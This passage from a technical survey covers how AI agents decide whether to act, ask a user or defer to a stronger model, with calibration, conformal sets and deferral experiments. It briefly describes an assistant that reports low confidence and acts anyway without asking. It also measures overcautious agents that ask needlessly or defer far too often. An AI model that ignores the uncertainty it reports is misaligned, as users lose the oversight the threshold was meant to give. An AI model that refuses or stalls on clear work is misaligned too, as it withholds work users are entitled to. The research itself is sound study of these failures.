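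Perfect calibration doesn't guarantee a low loss either. Of the two calibrated assistants compared at the start, the one that always reports 0.80 never asks, and its mistakes add up to a loss of 80 units over 100 requests. The one that reports 0.95 or 0.20 has a total loss of only 36 units, including its questions. Shaikh therefore treats a high ECE as a warning, without taking a low one as assurance, and recommends the Brier score as the training target.

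Small calibration errors matter when mistakes are very serious. If a mistake is 100 times as bad as asking a question, the threshold for acting is 0.99. An agent that reports 0.99 on decisions it gets right 97% of the time acts with an expected loss of 3 instead of 1, where asking a question counts as a loss of 1. Few tests are large enough to tell a gap of 0.02 from chance. Having the agent always ask before such actions is safer.

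### Helpers that make mistakes, and evidence still to come

If the helper is right with probability q, the expected penalty for asking is the penalty for the request plus (1 − q) times the penalty for an error. Shaikh shows that the threshold then becomes q − (penalty for a request / penalty for an error). If a request has a penalty of 1 and an error has a penalty of 4, the threshold is 0.75 for a helper who is always right and 0.65 for one who is right 90% of the time.

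The helper's average accuracy is usually the wrong figure for q, because helpers tend to fail on the same hard cases as the agent. Shaikh tested two Qwen coding models on 257 programming tasks. The smaller model solved 62.3% and the larger solved 80.9%, but the larger failed 43 of the 97 tasks that the smaller failed. Even with a perfect rule that handed over exactly those 97 tasks, the two models together would have solved only 83.3% of the full set. A tester should measure q on the decisions that the agent would hand over.

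The cost rule also does not account for the option of gathering more evidence. In a simulation by Shaikh, an agent receives a little evidence about its own success at each of 40 steps. The penalty is 0.002 per step, 0.15 for a handover and 1 for an error, and the helper is right 90% of the time. At the last step, the best threshold is 0.75, as in the formula. At earlier steps, it is 0.02 to 0.08, because the penalty for another step is small. An agent that ignored future evidence handed over 68% of tasks and got 93.4% right, while an agent using the best rule handed over 40% and got 96.0% right. The simulation's assumptions held by design, so the size of the gain may not carry over to real agents. Still, an assistant that can search the mailbox in a few seconds should usually do so before it interrupts the user.

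### Acting when the set holds one action

Under KnowNo, the agent acts alone whenever its prediction set holds one action, regardless of the consequences of acting or asking. Coverage of 90% doesn't guarantee that 90% of the actions it takes alone are right.

Suppose an agent makes 100 decisions with 90% coverage, so ten of its prediction sets miss the right action. It acts alone when a set holds one action and asks otherwise. If 60 sets hold one action and all ten misses are among them, the agent acts alone 60 times and is wrong ten times, or one time in six. The other 40 sets all contain the right action, which raises average coverage to 90%, but the agent asks before acting on them. Misses tend to occur in smaller sets because a larger set has more chances to include the right action.

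Here, coverage limits the wrong actions an agent takes alone to 10 in every 100 decisions. The agent handles 60 of those decisions alone, so up to 0.10 / 0.60, or one in six, of the actions it takes alone could be wrong. This limit weakens as the agent does less alone. If only ten of the 100 sets held one action, all ten could be wrong.

Wang, Xie and colleagues (2026) state this limitation explicitly in *From Debate to Decision*. In their method, Conformal Social Choice, three language models debate an exam question over four rounds and give a probability for each answer. After each round, the system averages the probabilities and builds a prediction set. Like KnowNo, it acts alone only when the set contains exactly one answer. It passes larger sets to a person and sends questions with empty sets for full review.

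Their results on LogiQA, a test of logical reasoning, show the problem. With a target of 95%, the sets after the first round contained the right answer for 95.2% of 4,339 questions. However, about 630 of the 4,339 sets held a single answer, and 9% of these answers were wrong, nearly twice the 5% error level.

The system normally stops at the first round that produces a one-answer set. The coverage guarantee holds only for a round fixed in advance, so it doesn't apply here, and Wang and colleagues instead measured how accurate these answers were. The table compares their method with stopping as soon as all three models agree, for five of the eight MMLU-Pro subjects they used. The accuracy figures leave out questions settled only in the last round.

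| Subject | Settled by agreement | Right | Settled by a one-answer set | Right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Law | 87.7% | 67.9% | 6.2% | 90.0% |
| Health | 93.4% | 84.8% | 34.2% | 93.0% |
| Engineering | 90.1% | 82.6% | 52.6% | 95.5% |
| Physics | 95.1% | 90.9% | 87.2% | 95.7% |
| Mathematics | 97.8% | 94.9% | 98.2% | 94.6% |

The one-answer sets were more accurate mainly because the system passed the doubtful questions to a person. In law it passed nearly every question to a person, and the 90.0% comes from only about 30 questions.

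A plain confidence threshold did about as well as the sets. After the last round, the three models agreed on a wrong answer for 586 of 4,158 questions. The sets held more than one answer for 81.9% of these, but also for 31.9% of the questions on which the models agreed on the right answer. A fixed threshold of 0.95 on the averaged probability flagged 79.4% of the questions with wrong agreement and 26.8% of those with right agreement. Unlike the threshold, the sets also give the person who takes over a short list of possible answers.

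### Limiting the error rate among actions taken alone

A tester who wants at most 10% of the actions an agent takes alone to be wrong has to control that error rate directly. A useful first step is to plot the error rate against the share of actions the agent takes alone at each possible threshold. The assistant that reports 0.95 or 0.20 has two points on this curve, one at 80% of actions taken alone with 5% errors and one at 100% with 20% errors. The assistant that always reports 0.80 has only the second point. With a good confidence score, the error rate stays low until the share of actions taken alone is large.

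Shen (2026) proves in *Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models* that recalibration with a strictly increasing map leaves this curve unchanged, just as it does AUROC. Only the threshold attached to each point changes.

It is tempting to read the threshold straight off the curve, by taking the lowest one with an observed error rate under 10%. But a few lucky cases can make a bad threshold look good, and the more thresholds the tester tries, the likelier that becomes. Risk control allows for both problems. Shen's version works as follows:

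1. For each threshold, count the labelled decisions at or above it and the errors among them.
2. Calculate how likely so few errors would be if the true error rate were exactly at the limit.
3. Accept the threshold if this probability is at most 5% divided by the number of thresholds tried.
4. Use the lowest accepted threshold. If there is none, defer every decision.

Suppose 100 labelled actions score above a threshold and the limit on the error rate is 10%. If the true error rate were 10%, four or fewer errors would occur 2.4% of the time, and five or fewer 5.8% of the time. With a 5% cutoff, a single threshold fixed in advance therefore passes with up to four errors. If the tester chooses among 20 thresholds, the cutoff for each falls to 0.25% (5% divided by 20), which allows only two errors. The true error rate then stays under 10% with at least 95% probability over the draw of labelled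 cases, as long as new decisions come from the same source.

Shen applied this to the stated confidence of eleven open models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. The models answered ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, and TruthfulQA, whose wrong options reflect common misconceptions. Each test had 200 labelled questions for choosing the threshold. With a limit of 20% errors, only three of the 22 combinations of model and test had an acceptable threshold:

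| Model and test | Share handled alone | Errors among those |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 14B, ARC-Challenge | 99.8% | 8.1% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, ARC-Challenge | 93.3% | 10.8% |
| Qwen2.5 14B, TruthfulQA | 43.6% | 14.2% |

With a limit of 10%, no combination passed, even though Qwen2.5 14B got only 8.2% of the ARC-Challenge test questions wrong when it answered all of them. A sample of 200 labelled questions can show that an error rate is under 10% only if at most 12 of the answers are wrong, even before any correction for trying several thresholds. For most of the other models, raising the threshold removed few errors because their stated confidence barely separated right answers from wrong ones (the AUROC was between 0.47 and 0.66 for all eleven).

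A threshold chosen on one task can fail badly on another. When Shen used ARC-Challenge thresholds on TruthfulQA, all five models exceeded the 20% limit, by 1.3 to 30.6 percentage points. Recalibrating on each test reduced the excess for Gemma 3 12B from 12.6 points to 0.9, but left Llama 3.1 8B about 30 points over the limit. These tests used only multiple-choice questions. An agent's actions vary more, so thresholds, like recalibration maps, probably need separate labelled cases for each kind of action.

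### Passing uncertain steps to a stronger model

An agent can also defer to a larger model, which costs money but doesn't take up a person's time. In *ReDAct* (Piatrashyn, Kotelevskii et al., 2026), a small model proposes each action, and a large one takes over the step if the small model is too uncertain. The paper's best measure of uncertainty, perplexity, uses the average log-probability of the action's tokens, so it ranks actions in the same order as the geometric mean of the token probabilities.

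One study set the threshold by budget instead of by cost or error rate. The small model first completed 100 runs alone, and the study then used the threshold at which the small model would have called the large model about five times per run. This method needs no labels, but it doesn't guarantee a limit on how many wrong actions get through.

The main tests used ALFWorld, the simulated household, and MiniGrid, where the agent must find a key, open a door and reach a goal. For comparison, the researchers also deferred steps at random, at a rate meant to produce the same number of calls. The table shows the share of runs that succeeded with Qwen3-80B as the small model and GPT-5.2 as the large one.

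| Who decides | ALFWorld | MiniGrid |
|---|---|---|
| Small model alone | 68.3% | 85.5% |
| Random steps deferred | 77.0% | 93.0% |
| Uncertain steps deferred | 80.8% | 95.0% |
| Large model alone | 78.3% | 99.0% |

On ALFWorld, deferring about 15% of steps to the large model matched that model's success rate, and the whole test cost about $16 instead of $45. Most of the improvement came from using the large model at all, since deferring random steps produced 8.7 of the 12.5 percentage points gained on ALFWorld and 7.5 of the 9.5 gained on MiniGrid. The extra benefit of choosing uncertain steps is within the margin of error for this pair of models, though Piatrashyn and colleagues report that it appeared in every pairing they tried. Choosing uncertain steps also took fewer calls on MiniGrid, 3.5 per run compared with 4.5 for random deferral.

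On ALFWorld, the small model asked for help mostly late in the run. The researchers say this is because its uncertainty grows the longer it follows a bad course of action. By then it has already made some mistakes, and each call uses more tokens because the prompt includes everything so far.

Deferral also makes runs differ from the unassisted ones used to choose the threshold, as help did for ENCP. The ALFWorld agents made between 2.9 and 3.7 calls per run instead of the planned five. Random deferral, which ignores uncertainty, also fell short, with 2.7 to 3.7 calls, so part of the shortfall probably comes from runs that end sooner because the help worked. Piatrashyn and colleagues suggest correcting the threshold during a warm-up period with deferral switched on.

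Farzaneh and Simeone (2026), in *Think Short, Defer Smart, Act, and Repeat*, avoid this shift by calibrating on complete runs with deferral already in use. Their agent runs on a device with limited computing power and can defer to a larger model in the cloud. One threshold sets when it stops reasoning, and another sets when it defers. They try each pair of thresholds on its own set of runs and accept a pair only if the results show that the success rate is above a chosen minimum and the share of deferred steps is below a chosen maximum. They correct for the number of pairs tried, so that both limits hold with at least 90% probability.

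The two thresholds affect each other because long reasoning can make the small model overconfident. As it reasons towards a poor action, it becomes less uncertain about that action and no longer defers. Farzaneh and Simeone therefore use a probe on the model's activations to stop the reasoning once the intended action has settled. Compared with agents that only deferred, this cut the amount of reasoning by 43–65% on three tasks while meeting both limits. However, the limits were lenient, as the agent could defer up to 70% of its steps and the required success rate was only 22% on HotpotQA and 52% on household tasks.

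If no pair of thresholds passes, the agent works entirely alone. This keeps cloud use within budget, but it drops the minimum success rate requirement when the tester has failed to show that the agent can meet it. Shen's procedure instead defers everything, which is the better default for an assistant that can cancel other people's meetings.

Shaikh's coding system saves computation by handing tasks to a larger model while the small model is still writing. It handed over 37% of tasks, on average 29% of the way through, and solved 74.7% of all tasks with about as many generated tokens as the small model used alone. Waiting until the small model had finished solved 75.0% but took 41% more tokens than the small model alone. These totals count tokens from both models equally, so they understate the computation that handing over requires.

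### Whether help would change the result

All these thresholds are based on how likely the agent is to be wrong. Kiyani, Noorani and colleagues (2026), in *Strategic Decision Support for AI Agents*, argue that this is the wrong quantity because low confidence doesn't show that help would lead to a better action. They propose a threshold on the probability that help would turn a wrong output into a right one. They prove that this rule asks for help least often among all rules that miss no more than a chosen share of the cases where help would have corrected the output.

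If the helper is always right and the agent always follows the answer, help corrects every mistake. The probability that help matters is then 1 − p, and the cost rule still holds. Asking the user which meeting they meant comes close to this case. But the probability that help matters differs from 1 − p when the helper fails on the same cases as the agent, or when the agent can't use what it learns.

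The second problem appeared in a test of medical diagnosis, in which the models first diagnosed a patient from the initial symptoms. The help consisted of examination findings, laboratory results and answers to follow-up questions.

| Model | Right alone | Right with help |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 37.4% | 36.9% |
| GPT-4o mini | 44.1% | 54.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 49.8% | 76.5% |

If Qwen reported a perfectly calibrated confidence of 0.37 every time, the simple cost rule would make it ask about every patient. With costs of 1 and 4, that would raise its average cost from 2.50 to 3.52, because the extra information does not make Qwen more accurate. Asking every time would lower Gemini's average cost from 2.01 to 1.94, even though Gemini is more accurate than Qwen without the extra information.

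Kiyani and colleagues' own measure leaves something out too. Help corrected 10.6% of Qwen's diagnoses, but its overall accuracy fell slightly, so help must also have spoiled about 11.1% that were right. A threshold on corrections alone ignores this harm. A more complete rule is to ask when

(chance that help corrects the action − chance that help spoils it) × cost of an error > cost of help

Their experiments are weaker evidence against confidence scores than the diagnosis example. The scores they call confidence often barely separated the cases where help mattered from the others. But on mathematics problems, they got these scores by asking the model how likely an expert's input was to lead it to a different, correct answer. The poor result therefore shows that models are bad at predicting the value of help, but not how well a calibrated probability of being right would have worked.

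Their alternative is to learn the value of help from experience. The agent always asks when its score for the value of help is above a threshold, and sometimes asks at random when the score is below it. After each request, it compares the results with and without help, then adjusts the score and the threshold. With scores learned from the text of the task, this method asked less often than the models did when they decided for themselves in all 12 combinations of task and model, while missing cases at about the same rate. Without the random requests, the agent would have no way to discover that a score below the threshold was wrong. An office agent would therefore sometimes ask the user about a cancellation that looks obvious.

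A tester can avoid most of those questions by doing the comparison before release. The agent would choose an action for each of a few hundred labelled decisions, once alone and once with help. The tester would then count how many wrong actions the help corrected and how many right ones it spoiled at each level of confidence. If corrections become more common as confidence falls and help spoils few actions, a confidence threshold is good enough. If low-confidence decisions are no better with help, the agent needs a different helper or a separate score for the value of help.

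## Telling an unclear request from a hard choice of action

The office assistant's best response can differ even when its confidences (0.62 for cancelling Tuesday's meeting and 0.30 for Thursday's) and its two-action prediction set stay the same. If only the user knows which meeting to cancel, the assistant should ask. If the answer is in Sam's message, it should read the mailbox. If the user just wants a free slot this week and doesn't mind which meeting is cancelled, it should cancel one.

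An, Xuan and colleagues (2026), in *Vision*, make this argument about home assistants that act without being told to. If an assistant predicts that a user probably wants the lights dimmed, it can dim them when the prediction rests on a long record of that user's own choices, but it should suggest or ask when the prediction rests mostly on what other people prefer. If the user has no fixed preference, more questions won't produce one, so the assistant should stop asking and pick the option that is easier to undo. They report no experiments, but three other groups have built and tested agents that try to separate some of these cases.

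### Counting needless and missing questions

An agent's help rate, the share of decisions on which it asks for help, counts both useful and useless questions. To separate them, a tester needs both clear and unclear requests, labeled as such. *When and What to Ask* (2026) reports how often the model asks at least one question when the task is vague and how often it answers directly when the task is clear. An agent that always asks scores 100% on the first rate and zero on the second.

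The rate at which agents ask questions on vague tasks can mislead on its own. Agents trained with *CLEAT* (2026), a method for teaching agents to ask, asked questions on 85.6% of vague tasks and made the correct decision on 83.95% of vague and clear tasks combined. Agents trained with other methods asked at similar rates on vague tasks but differed substantially in how often they decided correctly.

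Models also differ in whether they tend to ask for too much clarification or too little. *LHAW* (2026) tested models on long tasks with details removed. According to a judge model, GPT-5.2 asked for more clarification than it needed in 38% of the trials where it asked anything. Google's Gemini models were the most likely to ask for too little, in 31% of the trials where they asked anything.

The labels should also record whether the missing detail would change the best action. *AgentAbstain* (2026) pairs each case where the agent should hold back with a variant where it should act. *From Questions to Decisions* (2026) uses 43 planning tasks, such as assigning nurses to shifts, and uses optimisation software to find which missing facts would change the best plan. It also includes similarly worded facts that wouldn't change the plan, so an agent can't score well by asking about every gap.

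### Reasoning from similar cases before choosing

In *Introspective Planning*, Liang, Zhang and Fisac (2024) tried to reduce a robot's needless questions by showing its language model worked examples. They built a library of these examples from 400 labelled tasks. For each task, the model wrote several candidate actions, received the list of valid ones, and explained why they were valid. For each new instruction, the system finds the three most similar instructions in the library and adds their explanations to the prompt. The model then reasons in the same way about candidate actions for the new instruction.

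The robot can then narrow the options in two ways. In direct prediction, the model lists the options it considers valid. In the conformal version, the system keeps the options for which the model's confidence meets a calibrated cut-off, as KnowNo does. Either way, the robot acts if one option remains and asks for help if several do.

Liang and colleagues argue that success and help rates miss some errors. If a person says "bring the soda" and the set holds Coke, Sprite and an apple, the robot does ask, but its question includes an option that makes no sense. They therefore added six measures. Three track how often sets include options that don't fit the instruction, how often sets include unsafe options, and how often the robot is sure of an unsafe action. The other three are:

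- overask rate: the share of clear tasks on which the robot is unsure
- overstep rate: of the decisions on which the robot is sure, the share that are wrong
- exact set rate: the share of sets that contain all the valid options and nothing else.

The table gives results with GPT-4 Turbo, a model from 2023, on 200 instructions for the same kind of kitchen robot that KnowNo used. Both conformal methods had a target of 85%. All figures are percentages.

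| Method | Success | Help rate | Overask | Overstep | Exact set |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| KnowNo | 83.0 | 72.0 | 47.6 | 37.5 | 37.0 |
| Introspective planning, conformal | 83.0 | 60.5 | 3.2 | 25.3 | 53.5 |
| Introspective planning, direct | 99.5 | 68.5 | 3.2 | 3.1 | 94.5 |
| Direct, no library | 90.0 | 65.5 | 11.1 | 26.1 | 76.0 |
| Direct, library written without the valid options | 96.5 | 70.5 | 11.1 | 12.3 | 84.0 |

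"Success" here means that the set contained what the user wanted. The overask rates imply that 63 of the 200 instructions were clear and 137 ambiguous, so a robot that asked exactly when the instruction was ambiguous would have a help rate of 68.5%. KnowNo's help rate was close to that, at 72.0%, even though 30 of its 144 questions concerned clear instructions and it failed to ask about 23 ambiguous ones. The conformal version of introspective planning asked about only 2 clear instructions but missed 18 ambiguous ones, and the direct version asked about 2 clear instructions and missed 2 ambiguous ones.

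The overstep rate is harder to interpret because its denominator changes with the robot's behaviour. KnowNo was sure 56 times and wrong in 21 of those cases, which could include both wrong actions on clear instructions and guesses on ambiguous ones. The share of ambiguous instructions on which the robot doesn't ask is easier to compare. It was 17% for KnowNo, 13% for the conformal version and 1% for the direct one.

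A second set of 200 instructions added hazards, such as a metal bowl and a microwave. KnowNo had an overask rate of 51.3% and an exact set rate of 37.5%. The conformal version had rates of 6.4% and 58.0%, and the direct version had rates of zero and 93.0%.

Liang and colleagues also compared KnowNo with the direct version on 200 clear instructions and 200 ambiguous ones. With GPT-3.5, KnowNo asked about 67.0% of the clear instructions and 86.5% of the ambiguous ones, so a question from the robot was weak evidence that anything was unclear. The direct version asked about 14.5% of the clear instructions and 97.5% of the ambiguous ones. With GPT-4, KnowNo asked about 36.5% and 85.5%, respectively, and the direct version asked about 1.0% and 90.5%.

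Only part of the improvement over KnowNo came from the library. Having GPT-4 list the valid options without the library gave an exact set rate of 76.0%, twice KnowNo's. Adding retrieved explanations raised the rate to 84.0% when the model had written them without seeing the valid options, and to 94.5% when it had seen those options.

Liang and colleagues acknowledge the large gap between their direct and conformal versions. Part of it is by design, since a cut-off calibrated for 85% allows misses that the direct version happened to avoid. But the conformal sets were also less precise: on the instructions with hazards, 27.5% of them included an option that didn't fit the instruction, compared with 5.5% of the direct lists. One likely reason is that the conformal version assumes only one option can be right, so two valid options must share the confidence. Liang and colleagues tried asking the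 model whether each combination of options was exactly the valid set, but the resulting predictions were too cautious to be useful. For now, a tester who wants the conformal version's guarantee has to accept its worse record.

They also concede that the method can't tell types of uncertainty apart. Among their own instructions, "Bring me that soda" has one right answer, which the user hasn't made clear, while "Bring me a cola" allows either a Coke or a Pepsi. The exact set has two drinks in both cases, so a robot with a perfect exact set rate would ask which cola to bring even though the user doesn't care.

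### Stating two kinds of uncertainty separately

Matsnev has the agent report two numbers at every step. Before choosing an action, the agent rates its uncertainty about the request. Zero means the goal has one correct reading, 0.5 means the user probably has a preference that they didn't state, and 1 means critical details are missing. The agent then chooses an action and rates its confidence that the action will make progress. If its uncertainty about the request is 0.5 or more, it must ask for clarification, however confident it is in the action. Both numbers, with short explanations, stay in the agent's history for later steps. The method needs only a prompt, so it works with commercial models.

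The tests used 100 online shopping tasks and 100 household tasks in the simulator ALFWorld. Matsnev made half the tasks vague by deleting product details such as "black" or "leather", or by changing a household goal to something like "put a mug somewhere". An agent that asked about a vague task received the full goal and continued the task.

In the table, precision is the share of the agent's clarification requests that came on vague tasks, and recall is the share of vague tasks on which the agent asked for clarification. F1 combines the two and is high only when both are high.

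| Model | Shopping: precision | Recall | F1 | Household: precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 0.27 | 0.11 | 0.15 | 0.94 | 0.48 | 0.64 |
| DeepSeek-v3.2 | 0.55 | 0.70 | 0.61 | 0.59 | 0.93 | 0.72 |
| GLM-4.7 | 0.69 | 0.83 | 0.76 | 0.74 | 0.61 | 0.67 |
| Qwen3.5-35B | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.56 | 0.74 | 0.64 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.24 | 0.26 | 0.25 | 0.71 | 0.73 | 0.72 |

Agents that reported a single confidence figure could also ask for clarification, but they made worse decisions than agents that reported two figures. The better of two single-figure designs had an average F1 of 0.21 on shopping tasks and 0.50 on household tasks, compared with 0.46 and 0.68 for the two-figure agents.

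When half the tasks are vague, an agent that asks every time has an F1 of about 0.67. The two-number agents scored well below that on shopping and about the same on household tasks. Their accuracy, which also gives credit for not asking about clear tasks, averaged 68% on household tasks but only 49% on shopping, no better than chance. GPT-OSS-120B asked for clarification on 37 of 44 fully specified orders but only 12 of 47 vague ones. Perhaps detailed orders are harder to match to a product, and the agent asks when nothing in the shop fits. If so, it is mistaking a hard choice for an unclear request, which the second number is supposed to prevent.

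It is also uncertain how much the second number itself contributed. The prompt that introduces it includes advice to consider whether a real user would be happy with any valid option, and the agents that gave only one number did not get this advice. A fairer comparison would give all the agents this advice. Matsnev compared the agents' decisions to ask, which depend on the whole prompt, and did not measure how well action confidence alone would pick out the vague tasks.

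The threshold needs tuning for each model. On household tasks, raising it from 0.5 to 0.75 improved DeepSeek's F1 from 0.72 to 0.88 but cut GPT-5.1's from 0.64 to 0.07, because GPT-5.1 almost stopped asking. DeepSeek's recall also rose, from 0.93 to 0.98. A stricter threshold alone can't raise recall, but the model's ratings also changed because the threshold is part of the prompt and each setting used new runs.

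Request uncertainty may help predict whether a run will fail, although Matsnev reports that it is a poor predictor. For GPT-5.1 on the modified shopping tasks, the highest request uncertainty in a run had an AUROC of 0.205, compared with 0.890 for the last action confidence. A useless score would have an AUROC near 0.5. The formulas appear to treat high uncertainty as a forecast of success. If so, 0.205 means that more uncertain runs were more likely to fail, and the score is informative once reversed.

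Extra reporting may also distract the agent from its task. Average success across all the tests fell from 28.6% when the agent reported one confidence figure to 27.0% when it reported two and had the longer history. With at most 2,500 runs per method, this drop could be due to chance. Questions will probably help less in real use than in these tests, because Matsnev's simulated user always supplied every missing detail. In *From Questions to Decisions*, 43% of people's replies after an incorrect plan left out the fact that would have corrected it, compared with 7% of a simulated user's replies.

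### Acting, asking or correcting the robot

A robot may understand a request perfectly and still be unable to carry it out, and then a question to the user is pointless. Yuan and colleagues designed their system to recognise this case. A control program proposes ten movements, a second model predicts where each would lead, and Google's Gemini describes the results in words, such as "the cup is in the left bin". The system merges identical descriptions and adds "none of the above". Gemini then scores the options, and a conformal cut-off decides which to keep:

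- If one movement remains, the robot carries it out.
- If more than one option remains, it asks the user which they want.
- If only "none of the above" remains, a person takes over the controls, and the robot later learns from the correction.

The second and third responses have very different costs, since answering a question takes seconds and steering a robot arm takes skill.

Gemini's scores were overconfident when it rated the options directly, so Yuan and colleagues split the judgement into two parts. The model first lists what the user might mean, with a probability for each meaning. It then rates the options under each meaning, and the system combines the ratings:

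P(option) = sum over meanings of P(option | meaning) × P(meaning | request)

Suppose a user asks for a block to go in the hole on "my dominant-hand side", and all ten proposed movements lead to the right-hand hole. If the model rates the options directly, it assigns nearly all its confidence to that hole. If it first estimates a 0.2 probability that the user is left-handed, it assigns about 0.2 of its confidence to "none of the above", because none of the movements would suit a left-handed user.

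Yuan and colleagues tested this on one simulated task (putting a nut on a peg) and two tasks with a real robot arm (putting a cup in a bin and putting a block in a hole). Each task had 80 labelled instructions for calibration and 40 for testing, half of them ambiguous. The goals were to reach 85% coverage, to have two options in the set for each ambiguous instruction and one for each of the others, and to ask questions about every ambiguous instruction and no others. They report that the two-part score reached at least 85% coverage with fewer questions than the other scores, but they show set sizes and asking rates only as bar charts. When the model instead reasoned step by step about the instruction, it treated almost every instruction as ambiguous, and asking rates were often near 100%.

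Nearly all calibration scores on ambiguous instructions were between 0.5 and 0.7, so both valid options usually had a confidence of at least 0.3. On the other instructions, all but three scores were below 0.5. This difference is desirable, but it also means that most misses are on ambiguous instructions. With 80 cases and a target of 85%, the cut-off comes from the 69th score, so up to 11 calibration cases fall outside it, and most of those must be ambiguous. If all 11 were, coverage would be 100% on the other instructions and about 73% on the ambiguous ones. A stricter overall target would solve this, but a separate cut-off for ambiguous instructions would not, because the robot doesn't know in advance which ones they are.

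Without calibration or questions, the robot succeeded at the cup task on 80% of clear instructions and 50% of ambiguous ones. With both, it succeeded on 85% and 65%, and learning from the corrections raised these rates to 90% and 80%. Each rate comes from 20 trials, so the gain from 50% to 65% is only three trials. The robot requested unnecessary help on one of the 20 clear instructions and none of the ambiguous ones.

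The system also needed less human control than two alternatives. On the cup task, people intervened in 6% of the steps, compared with 10% when a person watched and stepped in at will, and 16% when the robot asked for help whenever several copies of its control program disagreed. With that last method, the robot may ask for help because the proposed movements differ, even if all of them would put the cup in the right bin. The 6% counts each question as one step, which may understate the effort of answering.

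### The right size for a prediction set

The best set size depends on the request:

| Situation | Good set | What the agent should do |
|---|---|---|
| Clear request that the agent can carry out | The one right action | Act |
| Two readings, and the user means one of them | Both actions | Ask which |
| Two actions, and the user accepts either | One of them is enough | Act |
| No candidate is right | Only "none of these" | Defer or look for another action |

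A set with one option can mean that the agent should act or that it should hand over. A set with two options can be correct, or it can be a sign that the agent is confused about a clear request.

Choosing the agent with the smallest sets at a given coverage can favour one that guesses. Suppose 30% of the office assistant's requests have two equally likely readings, and it always finds the right action for the other 70%. If it guesses on every unclear request, its one-action sets contain the right action 85% of the time. It meets an 85% coverage target with an average set size of 1 and asks no questions, but 15 of every 100 cancellations are wrong. An assistant that recognised every unclear request and included both actions would have an average set size of 1.3, so a tester who minimised set size would reject the better assistant.

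A more useful test compares the size of each set with the number of readings of the request that would lead to different right actions. The tester labels this number for each request, then reports the average set size separately for requests with one such reading and with two. The averages should be close to 1 and 2, respectively. A set can still have the right size but the wrong members, such as Tuesday's meeting with Sam and a lunch with somebody else. The exact set rate detects that error, provided the labels require only one action when the user would accept either.

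Detecting missing knowledge requires one more comparison, because whether a request is ambiguous depends on what the agent has read. Before the assistant opens Sam's message, its set can reasonably include both meetings, but afterwards it should include only one. A tester can run the same request with and without the message in the prompt. If adding the message shrinks the set from two meetings to one, the assistant needed to search. If the set still includes both although the message names Thursday, the assistant has failed to use what it read, and asking the user would only hide that failure.

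## Checking whether agents act on the uncertainty they report

A confidence threshold only helps if the agent follows it. In KnowNo, ordinary program code compares the model's confidence with the threshold, so the model cannot bypass it. In an office assistant without such code, the language model has to both report its confidence and apply the threshold. It can report a confidence of 0.62 that it should cancel Tuesday's meeting, then cancel it without asking, even if that is below the threshold.

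Suppose three assistants handle the same 100 requests. Each reports 0.95 confidence on the same 60 requests, where 57 of its choices are right, and 0.60 on the other 40, where 24 are right. The penalty is 1 for asking a question and 4 for making a mistake, so an assistant should ask whenever its confidence is below 0.75.

| What the assistant does | Questions | Mistakes | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
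| Asks about the 40 doubtful requests | 40 | 3 | 52 |
| Never asks | 0 | 19 | 76 |
| Asks about 40 of the 60 confident requests | 40 | 17 | 108 |

All three have a calibration error of zero. They also have the same Brier score and AUROC, because these measures use only the assistant's confidence and whether its proposed action was right. The number of questions doesn't distinguish them either, because the best and worst assistants both ask 40 times. The tester has to record the assistant's confidence at each decision, whether its proposed action was right, and what it did. An assistant with calibrated beliefs has calibrated actions only if it acts when its chance of being right is above the threshold and gets help when that chance is below it.

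*Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* provides good evidence that models use their confidence when deciding whether to abstain. Four models answered 1,000 multiple-choice questions, then saw them again with an option to abstain. Their confidence in the first round predicted their abstentions in the second, with an effect about ten times as large as that of the other explanations tested. When the researchers altered the activations of Gemma 3 27B to boost its confidence, it abstained less often, and suppressing its confidence had the opposite effect. However, they left a fifth model, Llama 3.1 70B, out of the analysis because it abstained on only 4% of questions. The prompt also said that it was better to be safe than sorry, and an agent's prompt in practice may not include that instruction.

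### Inferring a threshold from decisions

Even if a model's confidence affects its choice, the model may apply the wrong threshold. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju measured the thresholds of eight models on recorded human decisions: whether guests kept a hotel booking, whether a lender approved a loan, whether readers found a comment toxic, and which of two films a user preferred. Each model first made a prediction, then was shown that prediction and chose whether to implement it or defer to a person.

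The researchers varied the model's chance of being right by adding a hint to the prompt from a simple statistical rule, for example that 91% of applicants with a credit score above 700 got their loan. For each model, they plotted how often it deferred against the accuracy of the hint, fitted a straight line, and took the accuracy at which the line crossed 50% deferral as the model's threshold. A model that deferred 80% of the time at 60% accuracy and 20% of the time at 90% accuracy would have a threshold of 75%.

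| Model | Inferred threshold |
|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 53% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 56% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 81% |
| Mistral Small 24B | 85% |
| GPT-5-nano | 91% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 92% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | over 100% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | over 100% |

A threshold over 100% means the line would still be above 50% at perfect accuracy. Caution did not vary consistently with model size. The larger Qwen model was more cautious than the smaller one, while the larger GPT model was less cautious than its smaller counterpart.

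None of these thresholds is wrong in itself, since the prompts didn't specify costs, but a developer who also leaves costs out will get these defaults. If asking for help costs 1 and a wrong action costs 4, GPT-5-mini's default would usually have it act at a 55% chance of being right, for an expected cost of 1.80 instead of 1. A single threshold is also only a rough summary, because several models' deferral rates went up and down as accuracy increased. A tester should therefore look at the plot before relying on the threshold.

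### Inferring how accurate the model takes itself to be

The same plot can be used to estimate the model's belief about its own accuracy. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju removed the hint, measured how often the model deferred, and found which hint had produced the same rate. If a model defers 30% of the time both without a hint and with a hint of 85% accuracy, its inferred belief is 85%.

In 201 of 304 combinations of model and condition, the inferred belief was higher than the model's accuracy. Much of the error cancelled out in the averages. GPT-5-mini's belief averaged 80%, close to its accuracy of 78%, but in individual conditions it ranged from 38 percentage points below its accuracy, on loans, to 27 points above, on toxic comments.

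Belief and threshold were largely independent. Mixtral 8x7B had the highest inferred belief (97%) but also one of the highest thresholds. Correcting its overconfidence would make it defer even more, although it already deferred too often for most purposes.

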